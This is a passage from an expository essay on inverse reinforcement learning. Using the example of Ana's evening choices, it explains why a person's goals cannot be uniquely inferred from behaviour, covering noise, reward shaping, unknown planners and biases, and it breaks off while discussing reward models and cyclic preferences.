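The observer learns the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value, but not either factor separately. A product of 2 could come from a $\beta$ of 1 and a difference of 2, or from a $\beta$ of 10 and a difference of 0.2. Ana might care much more about seeing her father than about overtime but choose absent-mindedly, or she might care only slightly more and choose very carefully. With 100 evenings, the 95 per cent range for the product is about 1.4 to 2.6. With 10,000 evenings at the same rate, it would shrink to between 1.9 and 2.1, but the observer still couldn't separate the factors. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models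 of how people choose routes and activities, notes the same trade-off between the size of rewards and the amount of noise.

The product is enough to compare the strengths of one person's preferences, provided $\beta$ is the same in both choices. If Ana also practises rather than works on 73 of 100 evenings, the product for that choice is about 1, so visiting beats overtime by twice as much as practising does. But if her brother visits on only 73 evenings in 100, the observer can't tell whether he cares less about their father or is more erratic.

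Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined this model of noise with a prior, a probability for each reward function before any behaviour comes in. If the observer sees Ana take action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ on evening $i$, the probability of a reward function $R$ afterwards is

$$P(R \mid \text{diary}) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_i \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)}}{\sum_{a} e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a,R)}},$$

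where $Q^*$ is the value of an action if the agent does the best thing from then on. They argue for keeping the whole distribution because there is usually too little evidence for one answer. In their example, an agent keeps returning to a state from which its usual action leads, by chance, to one of three states, and a high reward at any of the three explains why.

Suppose the observer fixes $\beta$ at 1 and thinks the gap between visiting and overtime is probably small, with a normal prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After Ana's 100 evenings, the most probable gap is 1.8, rather than the 2 that the evidence alone would give. After ten evenings with nine visits, it would be about 1.2 rather than 2.2. If the observer is also unsure of $\beta$, only the priors determine the split between $\beta$ and the gap.

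### From evenings to whole routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to whole paths. They describe a path $\zeta$ by its feature counts $f_\zeta$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and take its reward to be a weighted sum $\theta^\top f_\zeta$. Earlier work by Abbeel and Ng had shown that if a model's average feature counts match the driver's, the model earns as much reward as the driver does, whatever the driver's weights are. But many different mixtures of paths have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the most spread-out one, which shows no preference between paths beyond what the matching requires. When actions have certain results, the probabilities are

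$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta^\top f_{\zeta'}}}.$$

To fit the weights, a program compares drivers' average feature counts with those the model predicts. If drivers use more motorway than predicted, the program raises the weight on motorway. It stops when the counts agree.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted 22 weights to the routes of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, using GPS records covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, against 72 per cent for a model that only minimised travel time. They report the weights in seconds of driving, so the weights express trade-offs, such as how much longer people will drive to avoid a turn. This avoids the problem with $\beta$, because the ratio of two rewards stays the same when both are multiplied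 by the same number.

### What the method assumes about order

Because rewards are single numbers, all these methods assume a consistent ordering. They also assume that the sizes of the differences between rewards are meaningful. They still allow Ana's choices to form cycles. Under the Boltzmann model, if she were indifferent between three activities, she would pick at random in each pair, and one round of three choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time.

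Assuming that rewards add up over time requires more of the same ordering. It rules out, for instance, a preference for two evenings to be alike, unless the state on the second evening records what happened on the first. It also gives the observer an ordering of means and ends. It treats the rewards as final ends, and the rest of an action's value, which comes from the later rewards it leads to, as its value as a means. Overtime tonight, for example, has value as a means if it pays for tomorrow's lesson.

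Stability requires Ana's consistent ordering to stay the same while the observer watches. This is different from requiring a means-end ordering or a justified one. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent's policy doesn't change with time or with what happened earlier. If Ana visited on 38 of the first 50 evenings and on all of the last 50, the pooled figure of 2 doesn't describe her in either period.

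The observer must also know Ana's planner, which is whatever turns her rewards into behaviour. This assumes a dependable means-end ordering, in which she tends to do what serves her ends, given what she believes. What she does depends heavily on those beliefs, as in the case of Williams's man with the petrol. Stuart Russell's original definition of IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir quote, therefore includes measurements of the agent's sensory inputs as well as its behaviour.

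A Humean can accept all this, because the planner only has to describe Ana accurately, whether or not reason requires her to take the means to her ends.

The formulas don't restrict what the rewards are for. Suppose another woman visits her father on 88 of 100 evenings because she enjoys frightening him. The observer gets the same product of 2. If the states record his face and she stays longer when he looks afraid, the method will find a high reward for his fear as easily as one for his smile. IRL therefore doesn't need a justified ordering of ends.

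An opponent of Hume might use the prior to give a low probability to rewards that no reasonable person would have. With a short diary, this might make the inferences more accurate, but only because people usually want reasonable things, which is a fact about people that a Humean can accept. Ramachandran and Amir's priors are also factual assumptions. One makes most rewards close to zero, and another, for adventure games, makes similar situations likely to have similar rewards. If the observer gave unreasonable rewards a probability of zero, they could never infer that the woman likes to frighten her father, however many visits they saw.

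### An end that looks like a means

The method assumes a means-end ordering, but it may not find the right one. The reason lies in a result about changing a reward without changing the best policy, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

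$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The additions cancel along any course of events, because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on arriving, once discounting is taken into account. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and that is the same for every plan available there. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, adding such terms and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Engineers call the first change potential shaping and use it to speed up learning, for example by rewarding a program for each step closer to its goal.

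For an observer, shaping can hide which thing is the final end. Suppose Ana is in a hall. She can walk to a door, wait there, turn back, or go through to a room, and once she has spent some time in the room the episode is over. The discount factor is 0.9. Here are two reward functions that she might have:

| What Ana does | Room reward | Walking reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stays in the hall | 0 | 0 |
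| Sets off for the door | 0 | 0.81 |
| Waits at the door | 0 | −0.09 |
| Turns back from the door | 0 | −0.9 |
| Enters the room | 0 | 0 |
| Is in the room | 1 | 0 |

The walking reward is the room reward shaped by a potential of 0 in the hall, 0.9 at the door and 1 in the room. If Ana goes straight in, the room reward gives her 1 after two steps, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at the start. The walking reward gives her 0.81 at once and nothing afterwards. If she waits one step at the door, the room reward is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and the walking reward is worth 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.729. If she sets off, turns back and stays in the hall, her total is 0 under both. The totals agree for every plan, so both rewards lead to the same behaviour, including the same pattern of slips if she is Boltzmann-rational.

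Yet the two rewards describe very different people. With the room reward, Ana wants to be in the room and walks to the door only to get there. With the walking reward, she wants to set off for the door for its own sake, dislikes waiting, hates turning back, and gets nothing from being in the room. Hume's man could explain why he exercises, but an observer who only watches Ana cross the hall has no such explanation.

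The two rewards lead to different predictions if the door opens on an empty cupboard and Ana knows it. If she has the room reward, she has nothing to gain by setting off. An observer who has learned the walking reward will predict that she sets off anyway, receives her reward of 0.81 and steps into the cupboard.

This prediction depends on carrying over the reward of 0 for going through the door. If the observer gave the cupboard a potential of 0 and applied the shaping formula again, stepping into it would have a reward of −0.9. That would cancel the gain from the walk, so the two rewards would no longer conflict. But the observer can't infer that −0.9 from anything Ana did in the old building. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that rewards for steps that can't occur can take any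 value without affecting behaviour.

### How much a second environment helps

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains open when the observer knows the planner. Their agent maximises reward plus a small bonus for being unpredictable, which leads to choice probabilities of the Boltzmann kind. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some chance, and choose a value $v(s)$ for each state however you like. Then exactly one reward function produces both:

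$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Here $\lambda$, which corresponds to $1/\beta$, is the weight on the bonus, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state. Two choices of $v$ give rewards that differ by shaping.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With two states and three actions, there are six rewards to find. The policy has only four independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves two unknowns, one per state. Cao and colleagues describe the basic difficulty as separating what an agent gets now from what it expects later. Ana's walk was ambiguous for the same reason.

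They prove that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the same agent in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different discount factor. The empty cupboard shows how a change of environment can help. Rawat and Rust report a later 2022 proof that a reward can carry over to new environments even if the observer hasn't fully identified it, provided the old environments differed enough in where actions led. Different discount factors are hard to find in people, since Ana would have to become more patient while wanting all the same things. A change of environment is more promising, but it also requires her ends to stay the same. If her father moves abroad and she stops visiting, the observer needs to know that she still cares about him.

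Skalse and colleagues ask the more practical question of whether the remaining ambiguity matters. Data are good enough for a given use if every reward that would have produced them gives the same result in that use. The room reward and the walking reward are interchangeable for planning Ana's route through the old building, but not for predicting what she does about the cupboard.

Their framework can also be used to compare kinds of data. Suppose the observer asks Ana whether she'd rather set off for the door, knowing that a phone call will interrupt her there, or spend the same moment in the hall. She gets 0 either way with the room reward, but prefers to set off with the walking reward. Preference learning can therefore settle some questions about final ends that watching her can't, as long as the options include unfinished courses of action. Comparing complete courses of events from the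 same starting point wouldn't help, because shaping changes all their totals by the same amount.

### Choosing one reward from the family

Since 2025, researchers have mostly accepted this ambiguity and tried to manage it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general states and actions, including continuous ones. For a fixed environment, the observer still cannot rule out shaping, or changes to the reward for events with zero probability.

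One remedy is to let the reward depend only on the state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition the environment must meet for behaviour to determine such a reward up to a constant. This restriction would exclude the walking reward, which treats waiting at the door differently from turning back. But it would also exclude valuing an activity for its own sake, as Ana might value playing the violin, unless the states record the activity.

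Another remedy is an anchor, an action whose reward the observer fixes in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this approach, first estimating the agent's policy and then computing the one reward that fits both the policy and the anchor. If the observer assumes that waiting has zero reward wherever Ana does it, the walking reward is ruled out, because it gives −0.09 for waiting at the door. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead targets the compatible reward that is best by a least-squares criterion, and bounds the error in estimating it from limited data. These guarantees cover how well a program finds its target reward, but whether that reward is Ana's depends on whether she really is indifferent to waiting.

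If no such assumption seems safe, the observer might average over the candidate rewards. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the best policy for the average reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, also propose a kind of average for new environments where the candidates recommend different policies. But averaging doesn't remove the danger. If the observer gives the room reward and the walking reward equal weight, setting off is worth about 0.4 on average, and the observer's plan sends Ana to the empty cupboard.

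A more modest aim is to recover only what a particular use requires. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) deals with games in which one player responds to another's strategy. Its aim is to find a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses, not the responding player's exact reward. In some games, though, an observer can't make even this error as small as desired, whatever strategy the other player adopts. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the question from rewards to an agent's whole picture of how its world works, and examines which actions remain possible in a new situation given everything the agent has done so far. For Ana at the cupboard, the answer would be that she may stay in the hall or may set off.

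### When the planner is slightly wrong

All of these results assume that the observer has the right planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think this is practically impossible for human beings, because the relation between what people want and what they do is too complicated for any simple model. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), studies what happens when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites it and a study by Hong and colleagues for the conclusion that reward inference can be highly brittle in that case.

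A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose Ana is indifferent between practising tonight, with a reward of 3, and working overtime, with a reward of 1. The overtime would complete her payments on a violin that arrives 20 evenings from now. If $x$ is the reward of getting the violin, then $3 = 1 + \gamma^{20}x$. With a discount factor of 0.9, $x$ is about 16.5. With 0.95, it is about 5.6. If her true discount factor is 0.9, an observer who assumes 0.95 will underestimate how much she wants the violin by a factor of about three. If the violin were 40 evenings away, the factor would be almost nine.

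The preferences an observer infers can depend on which standard model of noise the observer assumes. Ziebart and colleagues describe a driver with three equally good routes. At the first junction, one exit leads to the first route and the other leads to a fork between the remaining two. A driver who chooses at random at each junction takes the first route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A driver who chooses at random between whole routes takes each a third of the time. An observer who sees the first driver's behaviour but assumes that drivers choose between whole routes will conclude that this driver prefers the first route, though the driver may like all three equally.

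Wrong assumptions don't always ruin the inference. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents that hadn't finished learning, or that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered these agents' rewards with considerably less error than Ng and Russell's did. But the agents departed from the model in fairly mild ways, and the experimenters could measure the error only because they knew the true rewards, which someone studying Ana doesn't.

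More data doesn't correct this kind of mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that when the agent doesn't choose as the model assumes, the calculation still has a definite answer, but it need not be the agent's own reward. Similarly, when the states leave out a fact that matters, the learned reward can also reflect people's beliefs and the constraints they face, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. If Ana sometimes finishes work after the last train to her father's town has left, and the diary doesn't mention trains, the observer will conclude that she is less fond of him than she is.

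*Supervised Reward Inference* suggests gathering behaviour on tasks where the reward is known and using it to learn how rewards and behaviour are related. An observer could pay Ana to play a simple game and count how often she picks the option that pays more. That would give an estimate of $\beta$, assuming she wants the money and takes as much care over the game as over her evenings. So the observer has to know one of her ends before using her behaviour to find the others.

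## Telling a person's goals from a person's mistakes

An observer who knows neither Ana's ends nor how well she pursues them cannot rule out any reward function, however much of her behaviour they record, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. This observer is much worse off than one who has only misjudged her discount factor.

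### Any reward fits any behaviour

Their observer already knows the person's whole policy, so watching longer adds no information. A planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ are compatible with the policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$, and the observer has to find which compatible pair is the person's actual one.

The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner returns $\pi$ when given $R$. One such planner returns $\pi$ for every reward function, which proves the theorem.

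Suppose Ana visits her father whenever the trains are running and practises the violin whenever they aren't. Here are five explanations of her policy:

| Explanation | What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Her father's company, and music somewhat less | Does what best serves her wants |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows the rule about trains, whatever she wants |
| Greedy | On each evening, to do exactly what she does | Takes the highest immediate reward |
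| Anti-greedy | On each evening, not to do what she does | Takes the lowest immediate reward |
| Reversed | To be away from her father, and from music somewhat less | Does what worst serves her wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann call three explanations degenerate: the indifferent $(p_\pi, 0)$, the greedy $(p_g, R_\pi)$ and the anti-greedy $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$. Here $R_\pi$ gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. The indifferent explanation has no ends, while the greedy one makes every action a final end and nothing a means.

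The reversed explanation flips the sign of everything in the ordinary one. It works just as well for behaviour with some randomness in it. Ana's 88 visits in 100 evenings showed only that $\beta$ times the difference in value between visiting and overtime was about 2. That could mean a $\beta$ of 2 and a visit worth 1 more than overtime. It could equally mean a $\beta$ of −2 and a visit worth 1 less, because

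$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2)(1)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-2)(-1)}} \approx 0.88.$$

In the second case Ana would rather work, and reliably tends towards what she likes less. The two descriptions predict exactly the same evenings.

Watching her somewhere else doesn't help here, although it did with the empty cupboard. The observer knew the planner in that case, so her behaviour in a new building could show that a reward was wrong. Now the planner is unknown too, and each wrong reward is paired with a planner that also correctly predicts what she does in the new building.

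Acting on a guess can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues, who showed that whatever a machine does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible reward by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Suppose a machine must book one of two activities for Ana's evening, and the reward for each lies between −1 and 1. Booking the wrong one can leave her 2 worse off than booking the right one. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other way of choosing reduces it further.

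### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that writes a thing out in full. Take any pair that fits Ana. Running its planner on its reward produces her policy, so one more short instruction turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself:

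$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c.$$

The degenerate pairs are also not much more complex than the policy. We can describe one by writing out the policy and adding a line or two, such as "ignore the reward" or "give 1 to whatever the policy does". Their complexity is therefore within a small constant of the simplest pair's. Flipping two signs also adds little complexity, so the reversed Ana is about as simple as the ordinary one.

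The size of the constant depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the right pair has a one-character name. The proof covers only languages that express these few operations briefly, as ordinary ones do. Changing the measure of complexity doesn't solve the problem either. It remains if we count a program's running time. If we require a simple planner, the greedy pair qualifies, and if we require a simple reward, the indifferent one does. If we require the planner and reward to be about equally complex, the criterion admits a hybrid that treats Ana as indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

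Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proving it, that the reasonable explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. By "reasonable" they mean consistent with human judgments about rationality, and their evidence is mostly about how intricate those judgments are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. People also disagree about which choices are rational in well-known puzzles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

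This evidence shows that judges of rationality vary, but not that Ana's own goals and habits of thought are complicated once we know her policy. If her brain contains something like goals and a way of pursuing them, describing these might be the shortest way to describe what she does. The true explanation would then be only as simple as the degenerate ones, so we still couldn't use simplicity to identify it. The conjecture matters only for the stronger claim that the degenerate explanations are simpler than the true one.

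### Whether this is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

Hume also famously argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of this, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". They therefore use the term "normative assumption" for whatever the observer has to add.

The comparison is misleading because what Ana wants is a fact about Ana. Hume himself held that a desire is a state a person is in, much like thirst. An observer who infers Ana's desires from her behaviour is inferring one "is" from another, and the evidence doesn't settle which desires she has. Evidence can also fall short for facts that have nothing to do with norms. If a thermometer reads 40 and nobody knows how its maker marked the scale, the reading doesn't reveal the temperature, and a better theory of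 what the temperature ought to be wouldn't help.

An example in their own appendix supports this. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has two particular cards. She may call because she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and has concluded from his confident manner that she will lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. But her calculations differ in the two cases, and someone who could inspect them might be able to tell which one she was doing. They would still have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner, and finding that out is a hard but factual problem.

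We may rely on norms when we call something a mistake. Suppose Ana tends to choose whatever is nearest. We could describe this as a bias or as a taste for nearby things. If nothing in her mind favours either description, then choosing between them means deciding what counts as failing by her own standards, and we can fairly call that decision a "normative assumption". It needn't be a decision about which ends reason supports, though, since the standard could be Ana's own.

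### What the observer has to add

The reversed Ana is the easiest to exclude. On Smith's account of desire, wanting her father's company disposes Ana to seek it, and on Finlay's, wanting something consists in being moved towards it. On either account, a woman who always goes to her father's flat doesn't want to be away from him. So the observer can assume that people mostly do what they believe will serve their ends. A Humean has no reason to object, because on these accounts the assumption follows from what it is to have an end.

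That assumption restricts planners, but it isn't enough by itself. The greedy Ana satisfies it, since she gets what she wants every time. To exclude her, the observer also has to assume something about goals, for instance that people have far fewer final ends than things to do, and that those ends carry over from one situation to the next.

Assumptions about goals aren't enough on their own either. Suppose the observer has a list of ordinary human ends and knows that Ana's are on it. By the theorem, every end on the list is compatible with her policy given some planner, so the observer has learned nothing about which are hers.

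Philosophers of language arrived at a similar pair of restrictions in the 1970s. Donald Davidson asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings with no dictionary or shared history. His principle of charity requires the interpreter to find the stranger largely consistent and largely right about the world. He later extended the principle to values, arguing that we couldn't understand someone who shared hardly any of ours.

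David Lewis took on a harder version of the task, in which an interpreter starts with every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes and wants. One of Lewis's principles restricts the planner, by requiring the interpreter to choose beliefs and desires that make Karl's movements a good way of getting what he wants. Another, which Lewis also called charity, restricts the goals and beliefs to those we would have had in Karl's place. Lewis later explained that he needed both principles because we can scramble any beliefs and desires that fit a person's behaviour into a perverse set that fits it equally well.

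Lewis took one of his illustrations from Anscombe. If somebody asks for a saucer of mud, we want to know what it's for. They may be a potter, or be playing a joke. Lewis thought that craving the mud for no further reason would be unintelligible. But he called such limits presumptive, so enough evidence could overturn them.

Giving the desire for mud a low prior does not mean that reason ranks ends. Lewis can hardly have meant that it does, since he rejected the idea that desires are a kind of belief about what is good. Real cravings are stronger evidence against that reading. Some people with a condition called pica crave earth and eat it, and an observer who learns how common pica is should give mud a higher prior. If the prior expressed what reason supports, the number of people who want mud would make no difference to it. Spite also deserves a substantial prior because it is a common human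 motive, however little reason supports it.

For the purpose of inference, a prior over human ends is a claim about human psychology. Even if people often want things because they see that those things are worth wanting, an observer in a village of spiteful people would infer the villagers' goals more accurately from a list of spiteful ends than from a list of worthwhile ones.

The prior is still hard to check. The observer can't count how many people have each end from behaviour alone, because the theorem applies to a crowd as much as to Ana. The observer also has to rely on something else, such as what they know of their own wants, the biology that people share, or what people say about themselves.

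### Inferring temptations along with tastes

The most direct way to use such assumptions is to list the mistakes people might make and infer the mistakes and the goals together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* for simulated people walking to lunch through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Some walkers discount a reward $d$ steps away by a factor of $1/(1 + kd)$, which makes very close rewards unusually tempting.

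For example, let $k$ be 1, and suppose a donut is worth 6 and a café meal 10. If the walker starts four steps from the donut shop and six from the café, the donut is initially worth 6/5 = 1.2 and the meal 10/7, or about 1.4, so the walker sets off for the café. The route passes the donut shop. At its door, the donut is worth the full 6, while the meal, still two steps away, is worth only 10/3, so the walker goes in. A "naive" walker doesn't foresee this switch, but a "sophisticated" one does and may take a longer route to avoid the door.

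The observer assigns a probability to each combination of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise, then updates these probabilities using the routes the walker takes. In one test the walker ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the long way round. The observer gave a 59 per cent probability that this walker really preferred the café. An observer who didn't allow for temptation concluded that the walker preferred donuts and attributed the detour to noise.

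Evans and colleagues compared the results with people's judgments. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent (plus or minus 7 points) thought the walker preferred the café, which is hard to tell from an even split. The support was clearer in another experiment, in which 120 people first saw evidence that the walker liked the café, then rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the odd routes. People without that background wrote their own explanations and more often mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences. One suggested that the walker hadn't known there was a closer donut shop.

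The method excludes the reversed explanation because its noise model always makes the better option the more likely choice, and it excludes most of the other strange planners because they aren't on the list. Every level of taste for every restaurant, within set limits, was equally likely at first, so the observer needed no view about whether vegetables are a worthier end than donuts.

### Learning the mistakes from data

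An observer's list of the mistakes people make can be wrong or incomplete. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has misjudged how long writing takes. An observer whose list contains only impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

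They therefore tried to learn the planner with a neural network. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, moving around mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. After inferring a reward function, they worked out how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by following it, as a percentage of the most it could earn. The averages were as follows:

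| What the observer assumed | Reward earned |
|---|---:|
| The demonstrators are optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrators are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Nothing fixed, but the network starts out as a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| The true rewards are known for 7,000 of 8,000 examples | 89.5% |
| Neither a near-optimal start nor any known rewards | 2.6% |

The last version makes almost no assumptions about planners or goals, and the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. They scored 2.6 per cent for all 12 kinds of demonstrator, which suggests that they no longer depended on the behaviour. Yet this version predicted behaviour better than the others did. When the demonstrator was optimal and the walls of the maze moved, it predicted 72 per cent of actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version with a near-optimal start. The network seems to have found something like the indifferent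 planner. An observer can therefore predict accurately what Ana will do without understanding what she wants.

The network also planned inexactly. Even for an optimal demonstrator, replacing it with an exact planner raised the reward from about 87 to 98 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. Later work has largely removed this problem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) skips the planner and trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples with known rewards. It reports a score near the maximum on the same benchmark. It also proves that, with enough data, the method does as well as any could, provided later behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples.

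That removes the need to model people's mistakes, but not the need to know some of their goals in advance.

### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased person can reveal more about their goals than a perfectly rational one, as long as the observer knows the bias. Ana's 100 evenings are a small example. A perfectly rational Ana who preferred visiting would have visited on all 100, whether she preferred it slightly or enormously. The observer can learn anything about how strong her preference was only because she worked overtime on 12 evenings.

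The people in these experiments were all simulated, so the researchers knew their true rewards. In one experiment, a driver had to merge into traffic while an observer tried to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching one of them gave the observer about as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

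This depends on getting the bias roughly right. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as merely noisy, its inferences were often so bad that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. For example, a short-sighted walker might head for a small reward nearby because they can't see the large one beyond it. An observer that assumes only noise concludes that the two rewards are about equally good. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to improve on the assumption of noise. That is encouraging, but the simulated people had only one bias at a time, and real people have many.

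### Errors as a sensible use of limited thinking

Resource rationality is an attempt to derive people's mistakes from a single principle instead of listing them. It treats a person as choosing the best way of deciding, once the cost of thinking counts too. If $m$ is a method of deciding, the person picks the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid m] - \text{cost}(m).$$

Suppose checking the timetable takes Ana five minutes and saves her two minutes of waiting on average. She is right not to check, even though she sometimes misses a train. An observer who expected perfect planning would think she didn't much mind missing trains. The resource-rational account also predicts that she will check when missing the train would matter more, as with the last train of the night. If she doesn't, that is evidence against the account.

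This is appealing as a prior over planners because it permits many mistakes but not arbitrary ones. But the observer can't see how burdensome thinking is for the agent. If thinking about her father's illness is painful enough for Ana, almost any failure to visit him counts as a sensible way to avoid that pain. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes the burden of thinking as part of the agent's utility function, which moves it from the planner to the reward. The line between Ana's limits and her wants then depends partly on how we choose to write the model.

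Armstrong and Mindermann doubted that anyone could make the idea work in practice. They also objected that it assumes human goals are roughly evolution's goals. That is a good objection to explaining today's biases by what helped our ancestors, but it is weaker if the observer asks only whether Ana's way of deciding makes sense given her own ends and the effort it takes her now.

Recent work has made progress on measuring the limits themselves. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers the biases of someone who can attend to only part of a scene, and tests the method on simulated behaviour in driving scenarios taken from real roads. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) estimates features of a person's planning and looks for the environments that would reveal most about those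 features. Using such estimates to interpret Ana's evenings would assume that she plans the same way everywhere. Shah and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, because people may have special shortcuts for particular tasks.

Some mistakes also disappear with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that a person already acts nearly optimally. In one version, they assume only that the learner's average shortfall, compared with the best fixed way of acting, shrinks towards zero. In another, they assume that the learner's behaviour converges to Boltzmann rationality. They prove guarantees for some methods of inference under these assumptions, and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. So the observer can sometimes use a weaker means-end assumption than usual, one that allows Ana to pursue her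 ends badly today if she is getting better at it.

### Language models as a source of assumptions

Since 2025 several researchers have used language models to supply the assumptions that behaviour can't. Given a description of what someone did, *AutoToM* (2025) proposes a model of which beliefs and goals might matter, calculates how well they explain the behaviour, and adjusts the model if necessary. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) similarly combines a language model with inverse planning, and *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) uses language to build a new model of a rational agent for each situation.

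This approach is attractive because the observer no longer has to list the possible goals and mistakes in advance. Suppose Ana stands outside her father's flat for ten minutes and then goes home. A language model can generate possible explanations, such as that she forgot her key, lost her nerve or saw her brother's car. The observer can then use a planning calculation to compare how well each explanation fits what she did on other evenings.

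The suggestions ultimately come from what people have written about one another, and that writing shares many assumptions about what people want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that people must rely on such assumptions whenever they agree about someone's motives. But writing and talking are also behaviour, so the theorem covers them. The reversed Ana, for example, tells everyone that she loves her father. An observer who uses text therefore has to assume that people's accounts of themselves are mostly sincere and accurate.

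People also write more readily about some motives than others. If they admit to duty more often than to spite, an observer who relies on their writing will be slow to recognise that the woman visits her father to frighten him. More candid evidence could correct that. But if developers trained the language model to prefer the more creditable explanation, its prior would partly reflect what the developers thought people should want.

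## Goals that are cyclic, incomparable or changing

Most of the methods so far allow Ana to make mistakes, but they assume that her ends form a complete and transitive ranking that stays the same while the observer watches. People may not have such a ranking. They can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and they can have no preference between two things without rating them equally. What they care about can also change, sometimes because the observer is trying to learn it.

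### Why scores cannot fit a cycle

Reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers, usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the gap between two options' scores equal to the logarithm of the odds of preferring one to the other, so adding two gaps multiplies their odds. Suppose Ana chooses practising over visiting two times in three, and visiting over overtime two times in three. The odds are 2 to 1 in both cases, so the model predicts odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8, that she will choose practising over overtime. But when the observer offers her that choice, she picks practising only one time in three.

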